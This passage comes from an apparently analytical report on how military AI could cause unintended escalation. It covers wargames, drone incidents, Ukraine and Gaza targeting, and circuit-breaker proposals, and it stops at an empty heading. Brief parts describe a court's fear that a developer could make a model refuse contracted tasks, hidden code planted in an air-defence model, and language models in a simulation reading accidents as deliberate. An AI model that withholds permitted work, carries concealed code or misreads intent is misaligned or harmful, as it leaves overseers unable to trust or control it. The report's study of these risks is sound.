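On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it from performing tasks the contract allowed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

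Much of the remaining argument is about whether the 2018 law covers a supplier that means no harm. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence that they are hostile, and that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. CCIA, a technology trade association, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves other contractors unsure what might count as a risk.

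The court had not decided on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. For now, Anthropic has won in one court and lost in the other, and the loss lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems.

The dispute also shows that one company's terms can do little to restrain a military that has other suppliers. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies for "lawful operational use" on classified networks, where only one had been approved before. Kane and Chaudhry think it is a mistake to leave such decisions to private companies. They add that the government would have a stronger claim to be the only judge of proper use if it could test what it buys, and that it now has an incentive to choose the suppliers that ask for the fewest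 limits.

### China's armed forces

Military control is more centralised in China. All its forces answer to the Central Military Commission, a Communist Party body chaired by Xi Jinping, which can give orders without waiting for a legislature. China has still had trouble settling on a structure. At the end of 2015 it gathered space, cyber and electronic warfare units into a Strategic Support Force, and in April 2024 it dissolved that force and divided the work among three new ones. One of these, the Information Support Force, runs the networks that military AI depends on, but China has not publicly put a single command in charge of AI.

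The Chinese military also depends on outside suppliers. Researchers at Georgetown's CSET studied the military's purchasing records in 2021 and found that most of its AI equipment suppliers were private technology companies rather than state-owned arms makers. It therefore shares the Pentagon's problem of checking products that somebody else designed.

Outsiders can't tell how well China oversees its military AI, because it publishes nothing like GAO's audit. Political officers share authority with commanders throughout the armed forces, which gives the Communist Party a strong check on disobedience. But a political officer is no better able than anyone else to notice that software is mistaking buses for missile launchers.

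## How could ambiguous automation escalate a crisis?

Weak oversight makes surprises more likely, and a rival has to interpret them with far less information than the military that owns the system. Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* divides a crisis caused by military AI into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. The initiation may be a technical failure or a government's decision to use a system provocatively. The other government often sees only the action and its effect, such as a drone firing and a ship burning, and has to choose a response without knowing whether a failure or a decision caused them.

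### Thresholds that only one side sees

James Johnson, a political scientist at the University of Aberdeen, has written one of the fullest accounts of how AI could cause escalation that nobody wants. *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) starts from the strategist Herman Kahn's picture of escalation as a ladder with 44 rungs, from low-level crises to all-out nuclear war. Both sides recognise thresholds between some of the rungs, most obviously the first use of a nuclear weapon. A state escalates inadvertently when it crosses a threshold that it considers harmless but its rival considers significant.

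Johnson thinks AI adds new steps to escalation, and rivals have not learned how to rank their severity. Shooting down a drone may seem much less serious than shooting down a piloted aircraft, but the drone's owner may disagree. It is even less clear how hacking a targeting model compares with bombing the radar that supplies its data.

Johnson takes three causes of inadvertent escalation from a 1991 book by Barry Posen. The first is the security dilemma, in which a rival may see a defensive weapon as a threat to its nuclear forces. The second is the "fog of war", the confusion of fighting, which AI may worsen by giving leaders more information than they can check and less time to check it. The third is offensive doctrine. An army that plans to open a conventional war by destroying command centres and air defences may appear to be preparing an attack on the enemy's nuclear weapons.

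This argument is theoretical, based on Cold War scholarship and plausible scenarios, and Johnson admits that nobody knows how some of the newer techniques would work in a nuclear crisis. He also warns that the types of escalation overlap. For example, if a third country hacks Northland's nuclear command system and makes Southland look responsible, Northland may deliberately retaliate against the wrong country.

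CSET's *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage* examines the technical failures that could set off such a chain. It links accidental escalation to attacks that use AI or interfere with an enemy's AI, inadvertent escalation to bad information, and deliberate escalation to the discovery that someone has tampered with an important system. It also identifies a dilemma. Leaders want AI because it reduces their uncertainty about the battlefield and the enemy, but relying on it makes them uncertain about when the AI will fail and how badly.

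### Unclear intent

Suppose a Southland drone accidentally fires on a Northland patrol ship, and Northland can't tell whether anyone ordered the shot. If Northland assumes someone did and sinks a Southland ship in return, Southland sees an attack far out of proportion to anything it intended. Southland's reply will then be deliberate, and the accident will have led to war within three attacks.

Southland can say that the drone malfunctioned, but a guilty government would say the same. To prove it, Southland might have to hand over the drone's software and records, which could show Northland how to defeat the rest of the fleet. Southland's engineers may not even know what went wrong. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that a state badly damages its rival's trust if it can't explain such a failure convincingly or guarantee that it won't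 happen again.

This problem predates today's AI. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) asked whether a drone crossing a border is a mistake or an act of aggression, "and by whom". It mentioned the RQ-170, an American spy drone that Iran captured in 2011. Iran said it had taken control of the drone electronically, while American officials blamed a malfunction.

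Governments have also come close to acting on a wrong guess. In 1998, the United States was preparing for possible military action in Iraq when it discovered intruders in its military computer networks. The attacks came through Abu Dhabi, and investigators at first blamed Iraq. According to *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020), the United States even sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The attackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

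People tend to explain a rival's behaviour by its character and their own by circumstances, which makes them more likely to mistake a rival's accident for a deliberate act. Language models may share this tendency, since those that played national leaders in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) treated their opponents' accidents as deliberate.

### Lost signals

Leaders in a crisis communicate partly through what their forces do. A ship that fires across an intruder's bow shows that its government is serious but would rather not fight. This works only if the other side recognises the signal. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko et al., 2025) gives the example of an AI system that patrols a tense border and mistakes warning shots for an attack. It returns fire, or recommends that soldiers do. The side that fired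 the warning then has what looks like proof that its neighbour wanted a fight.

Engineers could train a system to recognise warning shots, but real examples are scarce, and officers sometimes improvise signals that no training data would contain.

Governments also have trouble showing restraint through machines. If a crewed ship tracks an aircraft and doesn't shoot, the aircraft's government can infer that the captain chose to hold back. If an automated ship doesn't shoot, it might have been following a rule, had a dirty lens or failed to recognise the aircraft, so the aircraft's government learns very little.

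The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 shows how human discretion can help in a crisis. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Joshua Keating, 2026) recounts a thought experiment in which Michael Horowitz imagined President Kennedy programming the US Navy to fire on any Soviet ship that tried to run the American blockade of Cuba. If Moscow had believed the Navy was programmed this way, the threat would have been very credible, because no American could have lost their nerve at the last moment. The real blockade was more flexible, and the Navy let the Soviet tanker *Bucharest* pass after its crew reported that it was carrying only oil. Programmers could have written an exception for tankers only if somebody had thought of it beforehand.

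Automation can also leave too little time for signaling. Stephen Herzog, who studies nuclear weapons at the Middlebury Institute, described to Keating a scenario in which the United States tries to hit a target in China with a conventional long-range missile. The launch fails, and the battle management software reassigns the strike to a submarine just off the Chinese coast. This is efficient, but China now has seconds rather than minutes to work out whether the missile is nuclear, and the United States has no time to tell China that it isn't.

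### Systems that outrun people

Two automated systems could also escalate a fight by reacting to each other before anyone understands what is happening. People who worry about this often cite the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index fell by about 9 per cent, much of it within minutes, and then recovered most of the loss within an hour. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* explains that a large sale of contracts tied to the S&P 500 index set off high-frequency trading programs, which rapidly traded the falling contracts back and forth and amplified the decline. Some human investors then sold too, which made the fall worse. The crash is worrying because a program could follow its own rules correctly and still contribute to it.

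In a military version, Southland's radar might detect unusual drone movements and switch to higher power. Northland's software treats the stronger signal as preparation to fire and starts jamming the radar. Southland's software treats the jamming as the start of an attack and launches interceptors. Both sides have lost aircraft by the time either headquarters telephones the other.

Lin (2026) examines a slower version of this problem in the Taiwan Strait. One side interferes with the other's sensors, the other adapts, and the cycle repeats. Each round can leave commanders with a worse picture of events, while automation shortens the time they have to act on it. Lin argues that a crisis can become unstable this way even when everyone would prefer to calm it down.

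Some Chinese scholars write of a battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat becomes too fast for people. Some Americans call it "hyperwar". CNAS (2021) warns that governments might hand control to machines for fear of falling behind, and then struggle to limit or end the war.

But the stock market is an imperfect model for war. A trading program can buy and sell thousands of times without running out of anything, whereas missiles take time to fly and launchers need reloading. The comparison suits cyber operations, jamming and missile defence much better than it suits armies. Trading programs are also allowed to trade on their own, but a military exchange can escalate out of control only if both sides have let software act without approval, or if people approve whatever it recommends. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely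 to let machines decide on a nuclear launch, but it includes machine speed among the ways AI could make people more likely to choose war.

Other differences make war more dangerous than trading. Stock exchanges have common rules, and after the Flash Crash they cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, but nobody can undo the sinking of a ship. Enemies also try to deceive each other's systems, so military software would face stranger inputs than trading programs do. The most likely result is probably a skirmish that lasts a few minutes, after which leaders have to decide what it meant. The risk of a "flash war" would then depend heavily on whether they thought the skirmish was an accident.

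### False information

Software can also contribute to a war by misinforming the people who give the orders. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report warned the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military began planning to intercept the ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed for CNN that the report was false and that its author had used AI to produce it. One of CNN's sources thought the incident had "almost started a war". Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, adds that military planes were already in the air when someone discovered the mistake.

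If the Americans had boarded the ship, China would have seen them seize a harmless cargo and correctly concluded that their government had ordered it. Every weapon would have worked as intended, so the true explanation, that an analyst had relied on faulty software, would have been hard to believe.

The story rests on anonymous sources, and the public doesn't know exactly how the analyst used AI or how the error was discovered. Keating calls the error a textbook case of automation bias, but it could also have been ordinary carelessness. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who runs wargames at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that there were always bad intelligence officers who didn't question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier for them to feel confident while seeing less of the evidence.

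CSET identifies three ways an AI system could mislead decision-makers. An enemy might tamper with it, its developers might have trained it badly, or its users might ask it to do something it can't do well, such as judging a rival's intentions. Johnson's work suggests that false information online could be another source of error. After a terrorist attack in Kashmir in 2019, false stories and doctored images on social media inflamed Indian calls for retaliation against Pakistan. Software that summarises public sources for a cabinet could pass on such material in the neutral tone of an official briefing.

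Directive 3000.09 would not catch these errors, because it doesn't cover software that only advises people. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, argue that policymakers have neglected such software because they assume that whoever makes the final decision is still exercising real judgment. Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, warns that stress and organisational pressure also make that judgment less reliable, especially when time is short.

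### Discovering a compromised system

A discovery can trigger escalation even without an attack. Imagine that Southland and Northland are close to war, and Southland's engineers find hidden code in the model that guides their air defences. They don't know who put it there, when, what it does or whether other systems contain it. Southland's leaders might strike while most of their weapons still seem to work, because they fear that Northland could disable them. CSET considers this a path to deliberate escalation if war already looks imminent.

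Northland's spies might have entered the system only to find out whether Southland was about to attack. CSET's *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition* notes that a state may find an intrusion especially threatening, whatever the motive, if it could reveal how to defeat defences based on machine learning. Northland's effort to avoid a surprise attack could therefore have helped to start the war.

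Governments are using AI for more of their work, which creates more opportunities for tampering. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) report that more than 60 per cent of US federal employees now use AI daily, and argue that this gives adversaries more reason to secretly change government systems. Johnson describes a related paradox in which an army's dependence on one resource, such as digital information, gives its enemy a reason to attack that resource first and gives the army a reason to strike before the enemy does.

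The pressure would be worst if the compromised system supported nuclear forces. In other cases, discovering the compromise might discourage escalation, because a government that doubts its own weapons has good reason to avoid war. CSET's argument is strongest when leaders think war is coming anyway and waiting will weaken them.

### A drone fires on a ship

A simple, illustrative calculation shows why unreliable machines can make one leader more cautious and another more dangerous. Suppose Southland's drones often meet Northland's ships. In each encounter, let *a* be the chance that Southland orders a drone to fire and *f* the chance that a drone fires without an order. Assume the two never happen in the same encounter. When a drone fires, the chance that Southland ordered it is *a*/(*a* + *f*).

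If *a* is 1 per cent and *f* is 0.1 per cent, Northland should expect ten ordered shots and one unordered shot in 1,000 encounters. The chance that any given shot was ordered is then 10/11, or about 91 per cent. If Southland fields less reliable drones and *f* rises to 1 per cent, Northland should expect ten shots of each kind, and the chance falls to 50 per cent.

Northland's response depends on how sure its leader must be that an attack is real before retaliating. A leader who retaliates only when more than 60 per cent sure considers a mistaken strike one and a half times as bad as leaving a real attack unpunished. One who retaliates when more than 40 per cent sure considers it only two-thirds as bad. When the drones become less reliable, the more cautious leader stops retaliating. The other continues and makes ten mistaken strikes in 1,000 encounters instead of one.

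| Ordered shots (*a*) | Unordered shots (*f*) | Chance a shot was ordered | Mistaken strikes per 1,000 encounters, leader who needs 60% | Mistaken strikes per 1,000 encounters, leader who needs 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 91% | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 1% | 50% | 0 | 10 |
| 2% | 1% | 67% | 10 | 10 |

The cautious leader's restraint now leaves ten real attacks unpunished. Southland may notice this and start ordering shots that it can blame on the software. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics* foresaw a government dismissing such an act as an unfortunate but unavoidable exception. If *a* rises to 2 per cent, the chance that a shot was ordered becomes 67 per cent, and a cautious leader who realises this will start retaliating again. Genuine malfunctions will then bring retaliation too, because Southland's deliberate attacks have made its claims of malfunction less believable.

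Southland can hide more attacks if its drones are less reliable. If Northland's leader must be 60 per cent sure that a shot was deliberate, Southland can raise its attack rate, *a*, to one and a half times the malfunction rate, *f*, before crossing that threshold. That allows 15 deniable attacks in 1,000 encounters if *f* is 1 per cent, but only one or two if *f* is 0.1 per cent. Northland would also struggle to detect a rise from 20 shots to 25, since it could easily be chance and few crises last for 1,000 encounters.

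Baliga and colleagues use a formal model to analyse a similar problem in cyberwarfare. Several attackers face one defender, who has only an imperfect clue about who is responsible. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects that attacker more and the others less, so the others attack more as well, hiding behind the most obvious suspect. Southland hides behind its own faulty software in much the same way, although software doesn't respond to threats as a rival government would.

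In their model, a defender that can commit to a policy in advance should respond more strongly to some kinds of attack, but may do best to respond less to those that are especially hard to attribute. Collecting better evidence doesn't always strengthen deterrence, because a defender that pursues too much certainty can embolden attackers. Northland would therefore be unwise to promise retaliation for every shot or to demand proof before any response. It could answer doubtful cases with something milder, such as keeping Southland's drones further from its ships.

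### The case that ambiguity helps

Some writers think these fears are exaggerated, or even that ambiguity can keep the peace. A government that wants to avoid war can accept a rival's claim of malfunction without looking weak, whether or not it believes the claim. There is precedent for such pretence in the Korean War, when Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones and the US government mostly kept quiet about what it knew, partly because public anger might have widened the war.

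*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), a study of how wars between smaller powers might draw in larger ones, considers this objection. It concludes that AI is somewhat likely to make a great-power war more probable, but leaves open the possibility that deniability restrains escalation and that AI helps leaders manage crises. It also notes that the superpowers calmed crises throughout the Cold War, though sometimes only barely.

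Uncertainty may also make people back down. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) compares automated nuclear threats with ordinary ones, partly through a study of British members of parliament. Its three studies gave somewhat inconsistent results, but each found some evidence that automation could help a state coerce its opponent. One suggested explanation is that backing down does limited harm, whereas a nuclear war could do almost unlimited harm, so people facing an unpredictable machine choose the safer course. This is reassuring if only one side has automated its threats, but if both have, each may wait for the other to back down. The finding also gives governments a reason to automate their threats.

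Software also doesn't panic, whereas the crew of the USS *Vincennes* misread correct data under stress and shot down an airliner. Johnson is mainly concerned about the danger, but he accepts that AI could reduce false alarms and help leaders understand what an adversary is doing. He thinks this might be particularly useful for countries such as China, whose early-warning systems have been less advanced than those of the United States and Russia. But software can still be wrong, and the people it advises can still panic.

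Perhaps the best objection is that leaders dislike losing control. Horowitz (2026) argues that the risks of AI could make decision-makers more careful about where they use it, including in early warning and strike. In a Hoover Institution wargame that Keating joined, every group kept the AI system in a mode that required human approval, but the game's script still had the system malfunction and fire on an American ship.

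This objection makes it less likely that a government will hand a whole war to machines. It is weaker for missile defences, which often can't wait for human approval. It also doesn't rule out the kind of false report that sent American planes towards a Chinese ship, because the people who acted on that report thought they were in control.

### Circuit breakers

If the danger is speed, one remedy is to pause the automated systems. Stock markets do this with circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far too quickly. During the Flash Crash, an automatic safeguard in Chicago paused trading for five seconds in the contracts at the centre of the crash, and their price began to recover soon afterwards.

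*Preventing a flash war* proposes a treaty that would require a circuit breaker in every military AI system. States would agree on a measure of escalation, based on factors such as how fast the numbers of combatants and fronts and the variety of weapons were growing. If the measure rose too quickly, autonomous weapons and decision-support systems on all sides would pause or scale back offensive action, while surveillance continued so that commanders could see what was happening.

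The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law acknowledges a serious problem with the proposal. No authority can stop both armies at once, the way an exchange can stop all trading. Each side would have to trust that the other's software contained the breaker and that nobody had disabled it, because a side that paused alone would be vulnerable to the other.

Escalation is also much harder to measure than a share price. Even in the stock market, the circuit breakers New York adopted after the 1987 crash didn't trip during the 2010 flash crash, because the overall index hadn't fallen far enough. Regulators responded by adding breakers for individual shares.

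A rival could also exploit the pause. Southland might seize an island slowly enough to stay below the threshold, or seize it quickly and rely on the pause to protect its troops while they dug in. It might even feed false data to Northland's sensors to trigger a pause just before an attack. The Center proposes designing the measure to detect subtler aggression and to let defenders respond in proportion. It accepts that defenders might lose some engagements if that avoids a wider war. But if defenders may keep shooting, their software or their officers must first decide who started the fighting, and the pause was meant to give people time to work that out.

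A narrower kind of pause looks more practical. Northland could program its patrol drones to fire no more than once without fresh approval, or to withdraw if their sensors gave conflicting readings. This requires no treaty, and Northland would benefit even if Southland did nothing similar, because one mistaken shot is easier to explain than twenty. Directive 3000.09's limits on the time and area of an attack are similar. Such limits suit patrols and surveillance much better than missile defence. They also work better if Northland can quickly tell Southland what happened, and if Southland has already seen enough of Northland's safeguards to believe the explanation.

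## What have real incidents, recent wars and wargames shown?

Nobody has documented an AI-enabled military system starting a war between states. The available evidence on that danger is indirect and comes from clashes over drones, wars that began for other reasons, and wargames in which officers and officials play through imaginary crises.

### Two lost drones

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an American RQ-4 surveillance drone, worth about $130 million, near the Strait of Hormuz. The two governments disagreed about whether it had entered Iranian airspace, and each claimed to have proof. President Trump first wrote that Iran had made "a very big mistake". Hours later he guessed that "a general or somebody" had fired in error, and noted that nobody was on board, according to RFE/RL's *Trump Appears To Downplay Drone Strike, Says 'Hard To Believe' Was Intentional* (2019).

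The United States still came close to retaliating. In posts archived by the American Presidency Project (2019), Trump wrote that his forces had been "cocked & loaded" to hit three sites. He said he stopped the attack ten minutes beforehand because a general expected 150 deaths, which seemed disproportionate to the loss of a drone. The United States launched a cyberattack instead.

By 22 June Trump had decided that the shootdown was "probably intentional", but he added that Iran had "targeted something without a person in it", according to Iran Watch's *Remarks by President Trump Before Marine One Departure (Excerpts)* (2019). He remained restrained even after changing his mind about Iran's intent, so giving Iran the benefit of the doubt can't be the main reason for his restraint. The absence of a crew and the number of Iranians a strike would have killed explain more of it.

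On 14 March 2023, two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea. According to U.S. European Command's *Russian aircraft collides into US unmanned system in international waters* (2023), they dumped fuel on the drone and flew in front of it several times before one struck its propeller, and the Americans had to bring it down in the sea. Russia denied any contact. It said the drone had flown provocatively towards Russian territory, then manoeuvred sharply and lost control, according to Overt Defense's *Russian Su-27 Collides with US MQ-9 Reaper* (2023).

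The Russian pilot's harassment of the drone was plainly deliberate, but American officials blamed the collision on bad flying. European Command's statement complained of "a lack of competence", and an official who had watched the video, quoted by Defense-Aerospace, called the contact "not a controlled tap". Two days later the United States published footage, which made Russia's denial harder to believe but couldn't show what the pilot had meant to do. Nobody had died, and neither nuclear power had much reason to fight over a drone. But The War Zone quoted an assessment that a hit a few inches further forward would probably have destroyed the Russian jet.

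We can learn little about autonomy from these cases. People operated both drones from the ground, fired the Iranian missile and flew the Russian jets. The doubts about intent concerned a general and a pilot rather than software. Both drones were hit, whereas the harder problem is a drone that fires without an order.

A closer parallel came in September 2025, when about twenty Russian drones entered Poland. Drones of this type usually fly a preset route, and jamming can push them off it. Trump said the incursion might have been a mistake, while Polish leaders insisted it wasn't. Poland and its allies shot down several drones but didn't attack Russia.

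In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, describes two incidents that come closer to a controlled comparison. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia publicly ignored it. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. But states don't always retaliate when they lose a crew. North Korea killed 31 Americans when it shot down a reconnaissance plane in 1969, and the United States mobilised a large force but didn't strike.

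### Ukraine: a weapon without an operator

For most of the war in Ukraine, attack drones have used AI for a fairly narrow task. An operator picks a target, and machine vision keeps the drone on it during the last part of the flight, when jamming often cuts the radio link.

A Russian attack on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 seems to have gone further, with software choosing one drone's final target. The drone hit a wall and exploded before it reached that target, killing Tetiana Bubynets, aged 19, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48, according to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026). Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators concluded that software had chosen the target in an investigation *The New York Times* published on 24 August.

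Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the examiners' evidence. The fatal drone belonged to a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Drones of this model, the Molniya, had cameras and a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars, but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The fatal drone's computer was not encrypted, so examiners could see the terrain images it used to navigate, and code that they say showed which kinds of target it was trained to recognise. They think an operator sent the drone to the petrol station and left it to find something there to hit, such as a propane tank.

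If they are right, this was an autonomous weapon system, although a person chose the petrol station. Nobody could call it off because it had no antenna. The physical evidence that no operator was steering is quite strong. The evidence about how the drone chose targets is weaker, because it depends on how Ukrainian experts read the code, and Ukraine is at war with the country it accuses. The *Times* reporters photographed computers in two other drones, but their article doesn't show the wreckage of the one that killed three people. Other coverage, such as The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), relies on the same investigation, so it isn't independent confirmation.

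Reports can also exaggerate what the software did. The evidence from Zaporizhzhia suggests that the drone was looking for fuel tanks and killed people because it flew into a wall, whereas Gault (2026), in *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War*, writes that Russian drones in Ukraine are "deciding which humans to kill". This does not excuse the weapon. Luke Moffett, who wrote a book on military AI, thinks that treating every fuel container as a target is probably a war crime (Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*).

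Ukraine says Russia has been testing target-selecting drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Ukraine is testing its own target-selecting systems in attacks in Russian-occupied Crimea, and the news outlet Meduza knew of no deaths from those attacks.

### The Middle East: faster targeting

The best-known uses of AI in Gaza and Iran are decision-support systems. Moffett reports that Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza, generated a database of about 37,000 potential human targets. Unnamed Israeli intelligence sources told journalists that the rules for using it allowed significant civilian deaths in a strike on one senior militant. The Israeli military has denied using AI to identify militants.

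In the war with Iran that began in February 2026, the American software Maven helped generate more than 1,000 targets a day, or about one every 90 seconds. Many teams can check targets at once, but even a large staff would struggle to give each target much thought. Moffett adds that the United States bombed more targets in the first 100 hours than the coalition against Islamic State had in over six months.

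On 28 February, in the opening hours of that war, an American strike on a girls' school in Minab killed more than 156 people, most of them children. A US inquiry found that the targeting data still listed the school as part of a military compound, although the two had been separate for years. Officials blamed the old data rather than the technology. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the strike was probably a war crime, because the United States had not done everything feasible to check what it was bombing.

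Moffett takes Minab as proof that fast targeting is only as good as its data. That is fair, but bad data can mislead a slower process too. In 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because intelligence officers had the wrong address for a Yugoslav arms agency and their databases still listed the embassy at its old site. Three Chinese journalists died. China rejected the explanation and crowds attacked the American embassy in Beijing, but China didn't respond militarily.

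The Belgrade bombing became a crisis between states because the victims were from a country that was not in the war. Russia and Ukraine had been fighting for more than four years when the drone hit the wall at Zaporizhzhia, and in the Minab case governments, not software, decided to attack Iran. These last two cases show that AI-enabled weapons can escape an operator's control and that fast targeting can go along with terrible harm to civilians, but not that either makes a new war more likely. A drone that jams the wrong radar, on the other hand, might start a war without itself hurting anyone.

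Public warnings often combine the two dangers. On 20 October 2026 Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, said that AI was "on track to crowding out human decision-making" in war. Global Issues' *AI on track to 'crowd out' human decision-making in warfare* (2026) reports that he also warned of error, miscalculation and unintended escalation, because many of the systems are opaque. The recent wars support his claims about the pace of operations and the shrinking role for judgment. His warning about escalation is a forecast, though it may well be right.

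Laurent Gisel of the International Committee of the Red Cross made a narrower argument that week, about control rather than escalation. He told Gault that people rely on machines more when they are tired, stressed and in a hurry, as most soldiers in a war are. That fits the experiments on automation bias.

### Wargames with human players

Wargames let researchers study crises that have not happened. They are better at showing how people reason than at measuring how often something happens, and according to War on the Rocks, expecting quantitative rigour from them is a basic misunderstanding. Lin-Greenberg still tried to achieve some by running the same game several times and changing one detail.

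He recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly divided them into seven teams. Each team played a planning cell at an American air operations centre. In the scenario, a fictional country called Katunia had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over an American ally's territory. Four teams were told the aircraft was a Predator drone, and three were told it was a crewed plane with four people aboard. Each team had 30 minutes to write a plan for its commander.

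All three teams that had lost a crew recommended a military strike, and none of the teams that had lost a drone did. Players who had lost a drone made jokes, and one of them asked where to bury the survivors. His team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." An Army colonel on a team that had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off." The drone teams still proposed sanctions, fighter escorts or a show of force, and one threatened to strike if there was another attack.

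Seven teams is a tiny sample, but the result is still informative because the teams were assigned at random. Suppose the type of aircraft made no difference, and three particular teams would have recommended a strike whatever they had lost. There are 35 ways to pick three teams out of seven, so the chance that exactly those three would be given the crewed plane is 1 in 35, or about 3 per cent, which makes luck an unlikely explanation. We still can't tell from these games how big the difference would be with other players or in another crisis.

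Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 US military officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average they wanted a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived, so deaths were not the only factor.

All this evidence concerns how Americans react to losing a drone that a person was flying, not how they would react if a rival's autonomous drone killed somebody. The players were also from the military, while politicians would make the final decision.

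In another wargame, however, Lin-Greenberg found that leaders may be more willing to shoot at a drone if they expect little retaliation. Lin-Greenberg's *The Remote Revolution* (2025) concludes that drones make conflict more frequent but each incident less likely to escalate. The total danger depends on both effects. For example, if drones tripled the number of clashes and halved the chance that each one escalated, there would be 50% more escalations.

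*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a RAND wargame set in a future where China dominated East Asia while the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance against it, and everyone had AI and autonomous systems. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's move-by-move account, China followed its AI's advice and sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the Americans. When that failed, China turned to submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship, then shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines. Japan and the United States decided this was too much and sank a crewed Chinese submarine. China answered with a full-scale missile attack on their fleets.

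Before the game, Wong wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anybody caring. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), she said that the first human deaths "really raised the temperature". That matches Lin-Greenberg's result, but the game also shows how the restraint he found can break down. China may have thought that attacking uncrewed craft carried little risk, but after enough of these attacks its opponents killed a crew.

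RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, but in the Sasakawa account, confusion about thresholds seems to have done at least as much damage. People chose the worst step, sinking the submarine, after misunderstanding the purpose of an AI-directed blockade and disagreeing about how much an uncrewed ship was worth. RAND also thought the most dangerous combination was machines making the decisions while people were exposed to attack, as on the Chinese side. The safest was people making the decisions while machines took the risks, but this left the United States and Japan reacting to China. These ideas are only suggestions, because they come from one game with no comparison group.

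CSIS ran a more controlled study, *Algorithmic Stability*, in 2023. Its 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, managed a crisis between two fictional nuclear powers. One group knew how much AI its rival had, and the other knew only that the rival had some. The groups didn't differ significantly in most respects, including how they rated the risk of nuclear escalation. But when the rival launched widespread conventional attacks, the group with less information hit back harder.

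CSIS says its results run contrary to the view that AI is inherently escalatory, but the study is too limited to show that. Both groups faced a rival with AI, so the study tested the effect of how much players knew about the rival's AI, not the effect of AI itself. With 29 players, it could also have missed a moderate effect. The one clear difference between the groups fits the worry that uncertainty about a rival's AI makes people more aggressive, but a study that runs several tests can produce one such result by chance.

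In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), Americans playing China faced two versions of the US National Security Council, one human and one AI. They moved more aggressively against the AI version, apparently in part because they expected it to avoid confrontation. The human council declined to use force to defend two groups of Taiwanese islands, but it sent ships to run China's blockade and called an attack on an American satellite an act of war. An adviser that is good at avoiding escalation in one move may encourage an opponent to escalate in the next. The report cautions that the players may have acted as Americans would, rather than as China would.

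More recent games cover different questions. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which players acted as senior American officials after a cyberattack that turned out to be the work of AI agents nobody controlled. That scenario is close to ambiguous automation, but every run used it, so the exercise can't show whether the players would have behaved differently if a rival government had been responsible. The Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* (2026), which was mainly about military value, tested long-range submarine drones in a war over Taiwan and found them useful but not decisive. A tabletop game by CNAS and the Hoover Institution dealt with collisions between uncrewed craft, and Breaking Defense reports that the game's experts wanted the United States to adopt safety protocols even if China refused or cheated.

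### Why a clean record proves little

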